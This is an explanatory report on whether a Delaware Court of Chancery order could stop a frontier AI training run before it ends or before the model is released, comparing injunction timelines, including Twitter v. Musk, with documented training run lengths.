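# Whether a Delaware court could stop an AI training run before it finishes

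## The court, its fast orders and the question of timing

The Delaware Court of Chancery is a trial court that hears disputes about how corporations govern themselves. Its judges (a chancellor and several vice chancellors) sit without juries and can order a company to do something or to refrain from doing it. The court matters outside Delaware because many large American companies are incorporated there, including several developers of frontier AI models, the most capable of their day. OpenAI and Anthropic both operate as Delaware public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside stockholders' financial interests.

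Imagine that one of these developers begins to train a model, and a stockholder believes that the company's charter forbids it, or that the directors approved it in breach of their duties. The stockholder can sue in Chancery and ask a judge to stop the training. But training ends by itself after some weeks or months, and an order that arrives the week after has nothing left to stop. So there is a question about dates here, apart from the question of who is right: if the plaintiff has a claim good enough for the court to hear, could a binding order arrive in time? ("Binding" covers any order that the defendant must obey now, temporary or final.)

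### Why the case would go to Chancery

Delaware keeps separate courts of law and equity, as Practical Law notes in its overview of the state's interim remedies. Roughly, a court of law awards money, while a court of equity, which in Delaware is the Court of Chancery, enforces duties of trust and orders people to do things or refrain from them. In *In re Covid-Related Restrictions on Religious Services*, Vice Chancellor Laster (2022) listed three grounds on which Chancery can hear a case: the plaintiff invokes an equitable right, asks for an equitable remedy where a court of law has no adequate one, or relies on a statute that sends the case there. Directors' duties are equitable, so a claim that directors breached them belongs in Chancery. Chancery can also hear a claim under the charter, because the plaintiff wants an order to stop, which damages could not replace.

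Asking for an injunction does not guarantee that the court will hear the case, though. Laster dismissed a challenge to pandemic limits on church services because the governor had lifted the limits more than two years earlier and the plaintiffs had no good reason to expect them back. A plaintiff who can point to a training run already under way should have less trouble showing that there is something for an injunction to stop.

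Whether the plaintiff would win is much harder to say, because the underlying claim is largely untested. The court first ruled on the duties of public benefit corporation directors only in July 2026, in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, a case about the emergency financing of a student lender. Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, describe the duty as a balance between the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the company's chosen public benefit. A statutory safe harbor protects directors whose decision was informed, disinterested and not so bad that nobody of sound judgment would approve it. Sidley's *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* (2026) explains that the plaintiffs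 lost because they attacked only the price, when they had to plead that the directors failed to inform themselves about all three interests. A complaint about an AI model would presumably start from the public benefit and the people affected, and the court has not yet ruled on one like that.

Greco and Guarnera (2026), in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, cite the case under a 2025 docket number. At least seven months therefore passed between complaint and dismissal, which is too long for a plaintiff trying to stop a training run before it finishes.

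### Asking the court to hurry

A plaintiff in a hurry files a motion for expedition, which asks the court to run the case on a compressed schedule. Expedition moves the dates up but doesn't stop the defendant from doing anything. Under the usual test, which Chancellor McCormick (2025) gave in *New York City Employees' Retirement System v. Byrne*, the plaintiff must show a "sufficiently colorable claim" and "a sufficient possibility of a threatened irreparable injury" if the case runs at its normal speed.

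"Colorable" means little more than "not frivolous". Vice Chancellor Will (2025), in *Chirag Mody v. Steven Aldrich et al*, explained that the judge treats the alleged facts as true and asks whether they would make out a claim. The judge considers evidence and factual disputes later. The threshold is low, but the Delaware Court of Chancery (2022) remarked in a dispute over a merger proxy statement that it is "not nonexistent".

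"Irreparable" harm is harm that money cannot make good or, in Laster's version, harm that the court cannot remedy after a final judgment. The plaintiff would argue that money cannot undo the creation of a dangerous model. The company would answer that it can always delete the model if it loses, which seems a decent answer until outsiders have copies.

### Four kinds of order

The court's fastest order is the temporary restraining order, or TRO. The plaintiff must show a colorable claim, imminent irreparable harm, and a balance of hardships in its favor. The record is thin, typically sworn statements and a complaint the plaintiff has verified under oath. In *Mody*, where a stockholder wanted to block a software company's share buyback, Vice Chancellor Will ruled on the written filings alone, eleven days after the motion.

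Most motions for a temporary restraining order (TRO) have trouble showing that the harm is imminent, which Laster defines as harm that will happen before the court has another chance to look at the matter. The pension funds in *Byrne* had this problem when they tried to stop the $8 billion merger of Paramount and Skydance. McCormick expedited the case but refused a TRO, because the companies were still waiting for a federal regulator and had set no closing date. She ordered the defendants to notify the funds before closing, ideally at least five business days ahead, so that the funds could try again. A judge could well do the same if an AI plaintiff's complaint is really about release and the developer has announced no release date. The plaintiff would be promised notice, and the training would continue. A plaintiff who objects to the training itself is better placed, since that harm is already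 in progress.

A company can also defeat a claim that harm is imminent by swearing not to take the step the plaintiff fears. In *Mody*, the software firm's chief legal officer swore that the firm would not buy back enough stock to lift its founder above 49.9% of the votes, and Will treated the plaintiff's remaining fear about the founder's control as speculation. A developer could likewise swear that it will not release a model before a certain date.

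The court does not always apply the light test. The Delaware Business Court Insider's *Chancery Applies Preliminary Injunction Standard to a Motion for a TRO* (2011) describes *Roseton v. Dynegy*, in which the court issued a 57-page opinion about a week after the first complaint. It refused the TRO under the stricter preliminary injunction test, which normally applies at a later stage.

How long a TRO lasts depends on whether the defendant had notice of the motion. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Amendments to Rules 46, 54–65.1...* (2026) contains the current text of Rule 65, in force since June 1, 2026. A TRO issued without notice expires within 10 days, unless the judge extends it for cause by up to 30 more days or the defendant consents to a longer extension. Without the defendant's consent, it can therefore last at most 40 days. The rule sets no maximum length for a TRO issued after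 notice. TROs without notice probably matter little here, because the plaintiff must show that the injury would occur before the company could be heard, which is hard to show when a training run lasts months. Plaintiffs often propose a length. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *American Messaging Services, LLC v. DocHalo, LLC* (2015), the plaintiff first asked for 60 days and then reduced its request to 30.

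A status quo order forbids stated acts while a case is pending, and the parties often negotiate it between themselves. When they can't agree, the plaintiff must show that the order will avoid imminent irreparable harm, that the claim has a reasonable likelihood of success, and that the balance of harms favors the order. The likelihood-of-success requirement is stricter than the merits test for a TRO, but the judge may still have little evidence. In *Salamone v. Gorman* (2014), Vice Chancellor Noble granted a status quo order in a fight over a company's board while admitting that the factual record was undeveloped. He ruled a week after the last submission. In a family dispute over an intellectual property company he took 86 days, so a contested status quo order isn't reliably quick.

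Such an order normally lasts until the trial court has finished with the case, but it can last longer. In *Soleimani et al. v. Hakkak et al*, Will (2024) kept a modified version of a December 2023 order in force while the losing side appealed.

The bigger worry for an AI plaintiff is that these orders usually focus on acts outside the ordinary course of business, and training models is ordinary business for an AI developer. In the family dispute, *Numoda Corporation v. Numoda Technologies, Inc* (Noble, 2014), the order mainly limited acts such as a sale of the company's intellectual property. A similar order would let the training run continue unless the plaintiff persuaded the court to name the run in the order. Even extraordinary acts may be delayed only briefly. The Delaware Business Litigation Report describes a 2013 decision under which, absent special circumstances, a company may go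 ahead after seven days' notice, and the other side can use those days to go to court.

A preliminary injunction takes longer because the parties first gather some evidence. The plaintiff must now show a reasonable probability of success, a threat of irreparable harm before trial and a balance of harms in its favor. The judge can issue the injunction only after notice to the defendant, and it lasts until the final judgment. In *Mody*, Will first planned a preliminary injunction hearing about 45 days ahead, but she later preferred to hear the company's motion to dismiss first.

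The slowest route is an expedited trial that ends in a permanent injunction, which has no built-in end date. The plaintiff must win on a full record and show that other remedies would be inadequate. In Laster's view, the harm no longer has to be imminent, because the court has no later stage to wait for. He concedes that Delaware judges have long stated the stricter requirement, but thinks they adopted it by accident. Even this route can be fast. McCormick pointed to a 2019 case that went from complaint to post-trial decision in 28 days, and Twitter's 2022 suit against Elon Musk was set for trial 97 days after the complaint.

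Rule 65 requires every injunction to describe the forbidden act in reasonable detail, so "stop building dangerous AI" would be too vague. To get an order before trial, whether a TRO or a preliminary injunction, the plaintiff must also give security, which is money to cover the defendant's losses if the order turns out to have been wrong. In *Mody*, Will counted it against the plaintiff that he had offered none. The cost of thousands of idle chips could make that sum enormous, and a plaintiff who starts looking for the money after filing loses days. Once granted, though, an injunction takes effect at once, and the company has to ask for a stay if it wants to keep training during an appeal.

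### The inequality

A *training run* is the continuous computation that sets a model's *weights*, the numbers that make up the model. Its length is the number of days from start to finish. Weights are stored as a file, so anyone who has the file can copy it and, with enough hardware, run the model. A *checkpoint* is a copy of the weights saved partway through the run. *Internal deployment* is the developer's own use of a model that it has not released. *Release* is when the developer lets outsiders use the model, either through a service on the developer's computers or by publishing the weights.

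An order arrives in time to stop the run if:

notice date + days to prepare and file + days from filing to order < end of the run

Failing that, it can still arrive in time to stop the release if:

notice date + days to prepare and file + days from filing to order < release date

The notice date is the day on which a potential plaintiff learns enough about the run to sue. It can fall long after the run began, so the plaintiff may have far less time than the full length of the run. The days to prepare and file cover finding a lawyer, drafting the complaint and swearing to the facts. The days from filing to order depend on which of the four orders the plaintiff seeks and on how busy or patient the judge is.

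In *Mody*, the plaintiff was responsible for most of the 88 days between the company's buyback announcement and the TRO ruling. The company announced the buyback on August 4, 2025. The stockholder sued 64 days later and moved for a TRO 13 days after that. The judge denied the motion 11 days later, citing his delay as one reason. The pension funds in *Byrne* lost time by suing only the members of a board committee at first and adding Paramount and Skydance a month later.

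Suppose a stockholder learns of a training run 60 days before it ends and needs 10 days to file. At the pace of the *Mody* TRO, with the motion filed alongside the complaint, the ruling would come on day 21, with 39 days of training left. On the preliminary injunction schedule that Will first had in mind, about 52 days from complaint to hearing, the hearing would fall on day 62, after the run had ended. A trial 97 days after filing would start on day 107, which would help only if the developer held back the finished model for at least 47 days after training ended, or longer if the judge needed time to write a decision.

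The two deadlines differ in what an order can still achieve. Before the run ends, a judge can forbid the company to continue. That prevents the final weights from being produced, although the company keeps its checkpoints and could resume from the latest one if it wins. After the run ends, the model exists, and the developer may already be using it internally. The judge can still forbid release, internal use, or both. An order to delete the weights is harder to obtain because, as Laster notes, a command to act requires a greater showing than a command to refrain, particularly early in a case.

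Release also changes what a court order can achieve, and how much depends on the form of release. A developer that offers the model as a service can still switch it off. If it has published the weights, other people have copies on their own machines. Under Rule 65, an injunction binds the parties, their officers, agents, employees and attorneys, and anyone in active concert with them, provided that they have actual notice of it. It would not bind someone who downloaded the weights and has no connection with the company.

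## How long frontier training runs last

The two inequalities above depend on when the run ends and when the developer releases the model. Developers rarely announce either date in advance, so the best guide is the length of earlier runs. The largest runs with a publicly known length took about three months.

### Documented lengths

Most of the figures come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of notable AI models. The database gives each model's training time in days but doesn't separate what developers disclosed from what Epoch AI worked out. At least one well-known entry, for OpenAI's GPT-4, isn't a disclosure. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* traces the usual figure of 90 to 100 days on around 25,000 chips to leaked data analysed by the research firm SemiAnalysis.

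A few developers have said how long their own runs take. The Allen Institute for AI publishes its models with their data and training logs. Its *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports about 56 days from the start of training to the evaluation of a finished model with 32 billion weights. Arcee AI, an American start-up, trained a model of about 400 billion weights on 2,048 Nvidia chips. Its *Trinity Large* gives the time as "just over 30 days", and The Decoder reports 33. *Apertus* (2025) estimates that training its open model with 70 billion weights takes about 90 days on 4,096 chips once everything is set up.

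| Model and developer | Published | Days | What the figure is | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trinity Large, Arcee AI | 2026 | 33 | Disclosure, base model only | The Decoder |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B, Allen Institute for AI | 2025 | 56 | Disclosure, all stages up to the first finished model | Ettinger and colleagues |
| Apertus 70B | 2025 | about 90 | Developers' estimate, not elapsed time | *Apertus* |
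| EXAONE 4.0 32B, LG AI Research | July 2025 | 133 | Database figure | Epoch AI |
| Grok 3, xAI | February 2025 | 90 | Database figure | Epoch AI |
| *Older runs, for history* | | | | |
| Llama 3.1-405B, Meta | July 2024 | 89 | Database figure | Epoch AI |
| Nemotron-4 340B, Nvidia | June 2024 | 92 | Database figure | Epoch AI |
| Mistral Large, Mistral AI | February 2024 | 104 | Database figure | Epoch AI |
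| Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Google DeepMind | December 2023 | 100 | Database figure | Epoch AI |
| Falcon-180B, Technology Innovation Institute | September 2023 | 180 | Database figure | Epoch AI |
| GPT-4, OpenAI | March 2023 | 90 to 100 | Estimate from leaked data | Transformer |
| GPT-3, OpenAI | May 2020 | 15 | Database figure | Epoch AI |

Grok 3, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Llama 3.1-405B and GPT-4 used the most computation of any models on Epoch AI's list, and each took 89 to 100 days to train. Olmo 3, Trinity Large and Apertus are much smaller projects, useful mainly because their developers explain what happened during the run.

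Epoch AI's list has no training time for any OpenAI language model after GPT-4, any Google language model after Gemini 1.0 Ultra, or any Anthropic model. So the public knows least about the run lengths of OpenAI and Anthropic, the two Delaware companies that a plaintiff seems most likely to sue.

Epoch AI's list gives 89 days for Llama 3. The 54 days people often quote is the period within pretraining over which Meta counted interruptions, so treating it as the whole run would put the end five weeks too early. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, isn't on the list. People usually quote $5.576 million of chip time for it, which Ettinger and colleagues cite as an example of reporting dollars instead of days. Converting that cost into a length requires the hourly price and the number of chips that ran at once.

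### Are runs getting longer?

Epoch AI finds that training runs for notable models of all kinds have lengthened by a factor of 1.2 a year since 2010. The estimate excludes models fine-tuned from an existing one, and Epoch AI gives no uncertainty interval for it. The models vary widely and include academic vision models that took a few hours to train.

Training runs for frontier language models are lengthening faster. Epoch AI estimates that their duration grows 1.4x a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.3x to 1.5x, so the typical run doubles in length about every two years. The estimate comes from 38 models released after 2020 that had an estimated duration and were among the five largest by training computation when they came out. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the logarithm of their training time against publication date, and obtained the interval by refitting the line to many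 random resamples of the models.

The largest runs since 2023 don't fit the trend of 1.4x growth a year. If run length had grown at that rate from GPT-4's 95 days, a run of Grok 3's date would have lasted about 180 days, twice what Epoch AI lists. A trend line that starts in 2020 includes the jump from GPT-3's 15 days to GPT-4's 95, and most of the lengthening among the largest runs seems to have happened in that jump. This comparison covers only four models, the newest from early 2025. Still, a plaintiff who hears in 2026 that a frontier run has begun shouldn't assume from the trend line that it will last six months.

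### The nine-month ceiling

Training runs may lengthen, but *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) argues on economic grounds that they should last no more than about nine months, because a developer who starts too early gets stuck with old chips and old methods.

Imagine a developer who wants a model finished by a fixed date *T* and must choose the date *S* on which to buy chips and start. Chips get better over time, so a dollar spent at *S* buys H(S) = H₀e^(gS) of computation per year, where *g* is the yearly rate of improvement. The run lasts T − S years. The total computation per dollar is therefore:

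H(S) × (T − S)

Waiting raises the first factor at rate *g* and shrinks the second, the length of the run, at rate 1/(T − S). If the run would last ten years, starting a month later shortens it by less than 1%, and better chips more than make up for the lost time. If it would last two months, starting a month later halves it. The best starting date is when the two rates are equal, which makes the run 1/*g* years long.

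In 2022 Sevilla and colleagues put *g* for hardware at 0.281 per year, which makes the best length for a training run 3.6 years. They took algorithms to be improving at a rate of 0.541. If a developer fixes the training method at the start, starting later gets it better algorithms as well as better hardware, so the rates add up and the best length falls to 1/(0.281 + 0.541), or 1.2 years. Budgets were also growing, at a rate of 1.03. If the developer must also buy everything on the first day, a later start means more money to spend, and the best length falls to about 6.5 months.

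Epoch AI has since redone the hardware and algorithms version with newer estimates. Chips now improve by 1.35x a year and algorithms by 3x, which correspond to continuous rates of about 0.30 and 1.10. The ceiling on run length is one divided by the sum of these rates, or about 0.72 years (8.6 months). The 90% interval runs from 6.1 to 14.2 months, mostly because the pace of algorithmic progress is uncertain (Epoch AI's own range is 2x to 6x a year). With training time growing by 1.4x a year, frontier runs would reach the ceiling in May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. The date depends on the starting run length, and growth at the same rate from Grok 3's 90 days would reach 8.6 months in about April 2028.

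Epoch AI left growing budgets out of the update because a company can add newly bought chips during a run, so it doesn't need to wait for the money. A correction that Sevilla and colleagues published in May 2026 complicates this. If the stock of chips keeps growing, most of the computation happens late in the run, so a developer who starts later loses little computation and can use a better training method for all of it. With the 2022 rates, the corrected formula gives a maximum of 10.2 months for this case instead of 1.2 years. With the newer hardware and algorithm rates and the 2022 budget rate, it gives a bit under seven months. So under the argument's own assumptions, the ceiling may be lower than nine months.

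One objection to the model is that it treats a chip purchase as if it served a single AI model, when the company still owns the chips after the run. It therefore overstates the cost of buying chips for a short run. Another objection is that chips improve in jumps, when a manufacturer releases a new generation, so a developer who waits three months between generations gains nothing. Sevilla and colleagues accept this but think it would shift the best length by only a few months.

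Developers also don't seem to chase the newest hardware as much as the formula requires. In a separate analysis of five recent chip designs, Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it. Companies use the chips they have, and they presumably also care about beating competitors to market, which the formula leaves out.

Sevilla and colleagues also address the objection that real developers don't work to a fixed deadline. They reply that many companies start runs at different times, and in any given quarter the company whose run is closest to the best length will have the largest model. They concede that the model doesn't apply well to a developer who rents a small part of a cloud provider's capacity, who should instead wait as long as possible and then briefly use a huge number of chips. Uncertainty also favors shorter runs, since developers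 don't want to commit money to a long project that may become obsolete.

Most of these points suggest that real runs will be shorter than the formula's optimum, so they do little to weaken it as an upper limit, though the limit isn't absolute. Epoch AI lists 296 days for OpenAI Five, a 2019 system that played a video game. The longest run it lists for a language model is Falcon-180B's, at 180 days. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* assumes runs of two to nine months, which seems a sensible range to compare with a court's calendar.

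### Where a run begins and ends

So far this report has treated "the run" as a single block of time. In practice developers train a model in stages, which can be untidy, as they were in the Olmo 3 project. Ettinger and colleagues began with *pretraining*, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large collection. This took about 9.5 days on 512 chips and then another 35 days on 1,024. They next spent 1.5 days training two versions in parallel on a smaller set of better data and merging them into one model, followed by a day of training on long documents. These stages took 47 days in total and produced the *base model*, which can continue a text but hasn't yet learned to behave like an assistant.

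*Post-training* took another nine days. The team first trained the model on worked examples, trying four settings in parallel, then on pairs of better and worse answers. The last stage was *reinforcement learning* (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for good results. It took about five days, at least one of which the team lost to technical trouble. After releasing the model, the team continued its best RL run for another 21 days on 224 chips to produce an improved version, Olmo 3.1.

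The run lasted 47 days, 56 days, or about 77 days with the extra RL, depending on which stages are counted. If a plaintiff sued on day 50 to stop "the training run," the company could say it had finished pretraining three days earlier.

Interruptions also complicate estimates of a run's length. Large clusters break down often, and developers restart from the latest checkpoint. Sevilla and colleagues mention that Meta, using 128 machines, couldn't train its language model OPT for more than a day or two without interruption. The main run in *Apertus* used about 6 million chip-hours, which would take 61 days on 4,096 chips without a pause, but the developers think 90 days is realistic once overheads are included. Sometimes a team abandons a run and starts over. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes initial runs that became unstable, after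 which the team changed how the model distributes work among its parts.

Rule 65 requires a specific order, but if the plaintiff asks for one that names a training run, the company can argue that a restart with new settings is a different run. An order against further training of the model's current weights, or of any copy or checkpoint of them, would be harder to get around. It would also cover a run that the company has only paused, as OpenAI did with RL training in August 2026.

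A broader order would face a different difficulty, because the final run is a small part of what a developer does with its chips. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which 9.6% went to the final runs of released models. The rest paid for work such as experiments, synthetic data and models that OpenAI never released. For two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, the shares were 12.3% and 22.6%. These are shares of spending and have wide error bars, but final runs are clearly a minority in all three cases.

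An order that covered only the final run would therefore let most of the research continue, and the company would keep what it had learned from its experiments. The small share also makes it harder for outsiders to tell that a run has begun, since a data center running experiments presumably looks much like one training the final model.

### What the company already has

How much an injunction achieves depends on how useful the company's checkpoints already are.

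Very early checkpoints are of little use to anyone but researchers, but those from the middle of pretraining can be more widely useful. Arcee AI published a checkpoint of Trinity Large taken after the model had trained on 10 trillion of its 17 trillion *tokens* (pieces of words). The company's technology chief, Lucas Atkins, told VentureBeat that it was "already one of the best performing base models in the world". He was selling a product, so he had a reason to exaggerate. But if he was roughly right, a court order stopping training at that point would have left Arcee AI with a strong model.

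That checkpoint had not been trained on instruction data, and Arcee AI warns that it is not aligned for safety or helpfulness. This could be a problem for a plaintiff whose complaint is about danger, because much of the training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests comes late, and an order in the middle of pretraining would leave the company with weights that lack it. The judge might have to forbid the use of the checkpoints as well as further training, or allow only safety training.

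Pretraining produces a complete base model, such as Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-Base*, which has been trained on all 17 trillion tokens but has had no instruction tuning or RL. Turning a base model into a usable assistant takes little time compared with pretraining. The Olmo team needed nine days and spent much of that trying out settings and evaluating the results. If a temporary restraining order took effect at the start of post-training and lasted 30 days, the company would lose a month and could then finish in a week or two.

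During reinforcement learning (RL), the company has a working model almost from the start, and each checkpoint is usually somewhat better than the last. The Olmo team released a model and kept training it, and Arcee AI later released a reasoning model, Trinity-Large-Thinking. There may be no single day on which the model comes into existence, and a court order stopping the run would mostly limit how good the model gets.

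### Could a developer simply finish sooner?

The length of a run is partly a choice. Grok 3 took about 17 times as much computation as GPT-4, by Epoch AI's figures, but slightly fewer days. As companies acquired more and faster chips, they trained larger models in about the same time rather than models of the same size in less time. EXAONE 4.0 took 133 days with less than a hundredth of Grok 3's computation, so a small model can take longer than a huge one. Arcee AI could pay for the machines for just over 30 days, so it designed its model to fit that time.

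In December 2025, Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Atlanta could do 23 training runs the size of GPT-4's in a month, or around 70 in the time OpenAI needed for the original (Lee 2025, *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*). Lee expected a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to be able to do over 225 a month by the end of 2027.

Lee counts 23 GPT-4 training runs that Microsoft could do in 30 days, but they would run side by side, each on its own share of the chips. Putting all the chips on one run wouldn't make it 23 times faster and finish it in a day and a third, because training is a sequence of steps. In each step, the computer processes a batch of text, works out how the weights should change, and changes them. The next step needs the new weights, so it can't begin until the previous one is done.

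Extra chips can therefore speed up a run only by splitting the work within a step. Larger batches provide more work to split and reduce the number of steps needed. Beyond a certain size, which researchers call the *critical batch size*, extra text barely improves the update, and most of the added computation is wasted. Sirovatka and colleagues chose their training algorithm partly because it raises this limit, and they increased the batch to about 134 million tokens partway through the run.

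Chips also have to exchange results within every step, and this takes up a larger share of the time as each chip does less of the arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that, with present technology, a run of three months or less can't efficiently use more than about 2 × 10²⁸ arithmetic operations, because beyond that chips spend more time moving data than calculating. Grok 3 used around a sixtieth of that, so today's developers have some slack. A one-month run would reach the limit at a smaller size.

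Finishing a run sooner also takes more chips. A run about fifty times the size of GPT-4's would have needed at least 200,000 of the roughly 500,000 chips OpenAI had at the time, according to an Epoch AI researcher quoted in Transformer. Finishing in half the time would take about twice as many, leaving few for research or customers.

A frontier developer probably can't finish a run within a few days to escape a court, but it may be able to save some weeks. The Olmo team doubled its chips after 9.5 days, which saved about 35 days if the speed also doubled. A defendant could do the same after receiving a complaint, unless its chips were already fully committed. The end date in the plaintiff's inequality can therefore move earlier while the case is pending. A plaintiff requesting expedition might sensibly ask the judge to make the company disclose the planned end date and give notice if it changes,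 much as McCormick ordered notice before the closing in *Byrne*.

### Between the end of training and release

The second deadline, the release date, usually falls later. Epoch AI notes in its work on chip lifespans that companies often announce a model weeks or months after training ends. Denain and Wu allow for a similar gap when they compare a company's spending with its models, matching each spending period to models released one quarter later. For MiniMax, that meant releases throughout 2025. The one-quarter gap is an assumption about research spending as a whole, and the final training run comes at the end of that spending, so the wait between training and release could well be shorter.

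The exact time between the end of training and release is hard to find because companies tend to announce a model without saying when they finished training it. If the gap is four to twelve weeks, which is a rough guess, a 90-day run would lead to a release between day 118 and day 174. A plaintiff who learned of the run on day 30 would have 60 days to stop the training but 88 to 144 days to stop the release.

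Those extra weeks are not guaranteed. The Olmo team released its first model before it began the last 21 days of RL, so the release came before training ended. A developer that works this way releases more or less the same model several times, and a plaintiff who misses the first release can still try to block the next. But because the Olmo team published its weights, including the intermediate checkpoints, an order after the first release could have stopped only the later improvements.

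## Twitter v. Musk: three months from complaint to trial date

Training takes roughly 90 days, with perhaps a few more weeks before release, so a plaintiff who wants a full trial needs a court that can prepare one in about three months. The Court of Chancery set out to do that in 2022, when Twitter sued Elon Musk to make him complete his purchase of the company.

Musk signed a contract on April 25, 2022 to buy Twitter, then a publicly traded social media company, for $54.20 a share, or about $44 billion. On July 8 he gave notice that he was terminating it, mainly alleging that Twitter had understated its number of fake accounts. Twitter sued on July 12, two business days later. It asked for *specific performance*, a court order that makes a party carry out a contract, and filed a motion to expedite the case along with its complaint.

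### What each side asked for

Twitter proposed a four-day trial starting on September 19, which was 69 days after the complaint. Musk proposed a ten-day trial starting on or after February 13, 2023, at least 216 days after the complaint.

On July 15, Musk's lawyers explained why they wanted a February trial, in a filing reproduced in full in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Twitter vs. Musk* (2022). Twitter had based its request on October 24, the date after which either side could cancel the deal if it hadn't closed. But the contract extended that date automatically once someone sued, so Musk's lawyers said the only real deadline was April 25, 2023, when the banks' commitment to lend the money expired. A February trial would leave time for a decision and an appeal before then. They also expected 30 to 40 *depositions* (sworn questioning before trial) of ordinary witnesses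 and at least 12 of experts, plus hundreds of terabytes of user data to analyze. They blamed Twitter for the hurry, saying it had spent two months resisting Musk's requests for information.

Twitter responded three days later in its *Plaintiff’s Reply in Further Support of Motion to Expedite Proceedings* (2022). It argued that Musk had promised to close promptly once the conditions were met, so the end date was an outer limit and gave him no right to wait until then. It listed earlier merger cases in which the parties had prepared for trial in 45 to 74 days, including one with 71 depositions. Twitter also argued that waiting was hurting the company. Musk could still veto some of its business decisions while refusing to buy it, employees and customers were unsure who would own it, and millions of its shares changed hands every day while the deal was in doubt.

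According to Twitter, Musk never disputed that the suit met the test for expedition. The two sides disagreed about how fast an expedited case should go.

### Delay as harm

Chancellor McCormick heard the motion by video on July 19, seven days after the complaint. The hearing lasted a little over an hour and a half. WHYY's *Delaware judge sets October trial date for Twitter lawsuit* reports that she took a ten-minute recess, then scheduled a five-day trial for October.

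Her main reason was that "delay threatens irreparable harm" and "the longer the delay, the greater the risk," as quoted in Fortune's *Twitter wins its bid for an expedited trial* (2022). The harm she meant was the "cloud of uncertainty" over Twitter, which already existed and would last until someone resolved the case. Twitter therefore didn't have to show that the harm would happen on a particular date, although a trial ending on October 21 would also finish three days before the disputed end date.

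Her other reason was that the work could be done in time. Law & Crime's *Delaware Chancellor Agrees to Fast-Track Twitter's Contract Fight with Elon Musk* (2022) quotes her as saying that the court "has been highly amenable to expedition" and that the lawyers would "rise to the challenge". Bloomberg Law's *Twitter Gets First Win Against Musk Over Deal Pullout* (2022) reports that when Musk's lawyer called Twitter's dates preposterous, she interrupted him to mention a 2001 fight between two meat companies that had gone to trial within three months. When he brought up a case of her own that had taken about a year, she replied that it had begun as the pandemic arrived. The article adds that Chancery often hears cases within five or six months of filing, so an October trial was fast even for this court.

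The parties then argued over whether to start on October 10 or October 17. Twitter said it could accept the later date if it got five full days (Feeley, 2022, *Twitter’s 5-day trial against Elon Musk to start Oct. 17 in Delaware*), and McCormick chose October 17.

### What had to fit into 97 days

The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Order Governing Case Schedule* (2022) set a deadline for every stage of discovery, in which each side obtains documents and testimony from the other and from outsiders. The table lists the order's main deadlines and what happened in court.

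| Date in 2022 | Days after complaint | Event or deadline |
|---|---|---|
| July 12 | 0 | Twitter files its complaint and its motion for expedition |
| July 19 | 7 | McCormick grants expedition |
| July 28 | 16 | McCormick signs the schedule |
| July 29 | 17 | Deadline for Musk's answer and for both sides' first document requests |
| August 29 | 48 | Deadline for handing over most documents |
| September 9 | 59 | Deadline for opening expert reports |
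| September 12 | 62 | Deadline for finishing fact discovery, including depositions |
| September 21 | 71 | Deadline for rebuttal expert reports |
| September 29 | 79 | Deadline for finishing expert depositions |
| October 6 | 86 | McCormick pauses the case |
| October 13 | 93 | Planned date for pretrial briefs |
| October 17 | 97 | Planned start of trial |
| October 28 | 108 | End of the pause |

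McCormick gave each side seven days to respond to a request for documents and limited each side to 25 written questions. To resolve complaints quickly, she required each side to name a senior lawyer, who had 24 hours to fix a problem or explain why there wasn't one. If they still disagreed after 72 hours, the two sides could write to her.

The lawyers wrote to McCormick often. In discovery, a company searches the files of particular people, whom lawyers call *custodians*. Twitter had agreed to search the files of 41, and Musk's lawyers asked for 22 more. Six days after the request, McCormick (2022) allowed one of the 22 in *Order Resolving Defendants’ Request for Additional Custodians*.

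Musk's lawyers also requested raw data on about 200 million accounts for every day of nearly three years. Ten days later, in *Twitter, Inc. v. Elon R. Musk, et al*, McCormick (2022) called the requests "absurdly broad" and ordered Twitter to produce, within about two weeks, data on 9,000 accounts it had already audited. The same day, she refused a six-day-old request to make Twitter search a longer period.

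Musk's side had agreed to search only two people's files, and still did it badly. Other people handed over text messages with Musk that he hadn't produced himself. His lawyers first named a handful of people who knew relevant facts, then named 491 five days later. McCormick ruled on Twitter's complaint about these problems in five days. She ordered Musk's side to obtain phone company records and gave Twitter more time to get evidence from third parties, but said that "trial is still on". She also ruled that day on Musk's motion to extend the schedule, and the trial date did not change.

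By late August the two sides had sent more than 100 subpoenas to banks, investors and Musk's friends, according to a New York Times report in the NZ Herald. By mid-September Musk's side was on its seventh discovery motion, according to a letter in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Twitter, Inc. v. Elon R. Musk et al* (2022). The docket had at least 714 entries by October 6, more than eight a day since the complaint. An article in Delaware Lawyer (2022) says Musk's side tried to turn a simple dispute into an examination of Twitter's whole business, and describes McCormick's discovery rulings as prompt. Slower rulings could easily have delayed the October trial.

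### How it ended

In early October, Musk said he would buy Twitter at the original price after all, and asked McCormick to pause the case. Twitter objected that his promise didn't ensure a quick enough closing. On October 6, eleven days before the trial, McCormick paused the case until 5 p.m. on October 28. If the purchase hadn't closed by then, the lawyers were to email her that evening for trial dates in November. The purchase closed (Pileggi, 2022, *Delaware Court of Chancery Stays Trial in Twitter, Inc. v. Musk*), so there was no trial or judgment.

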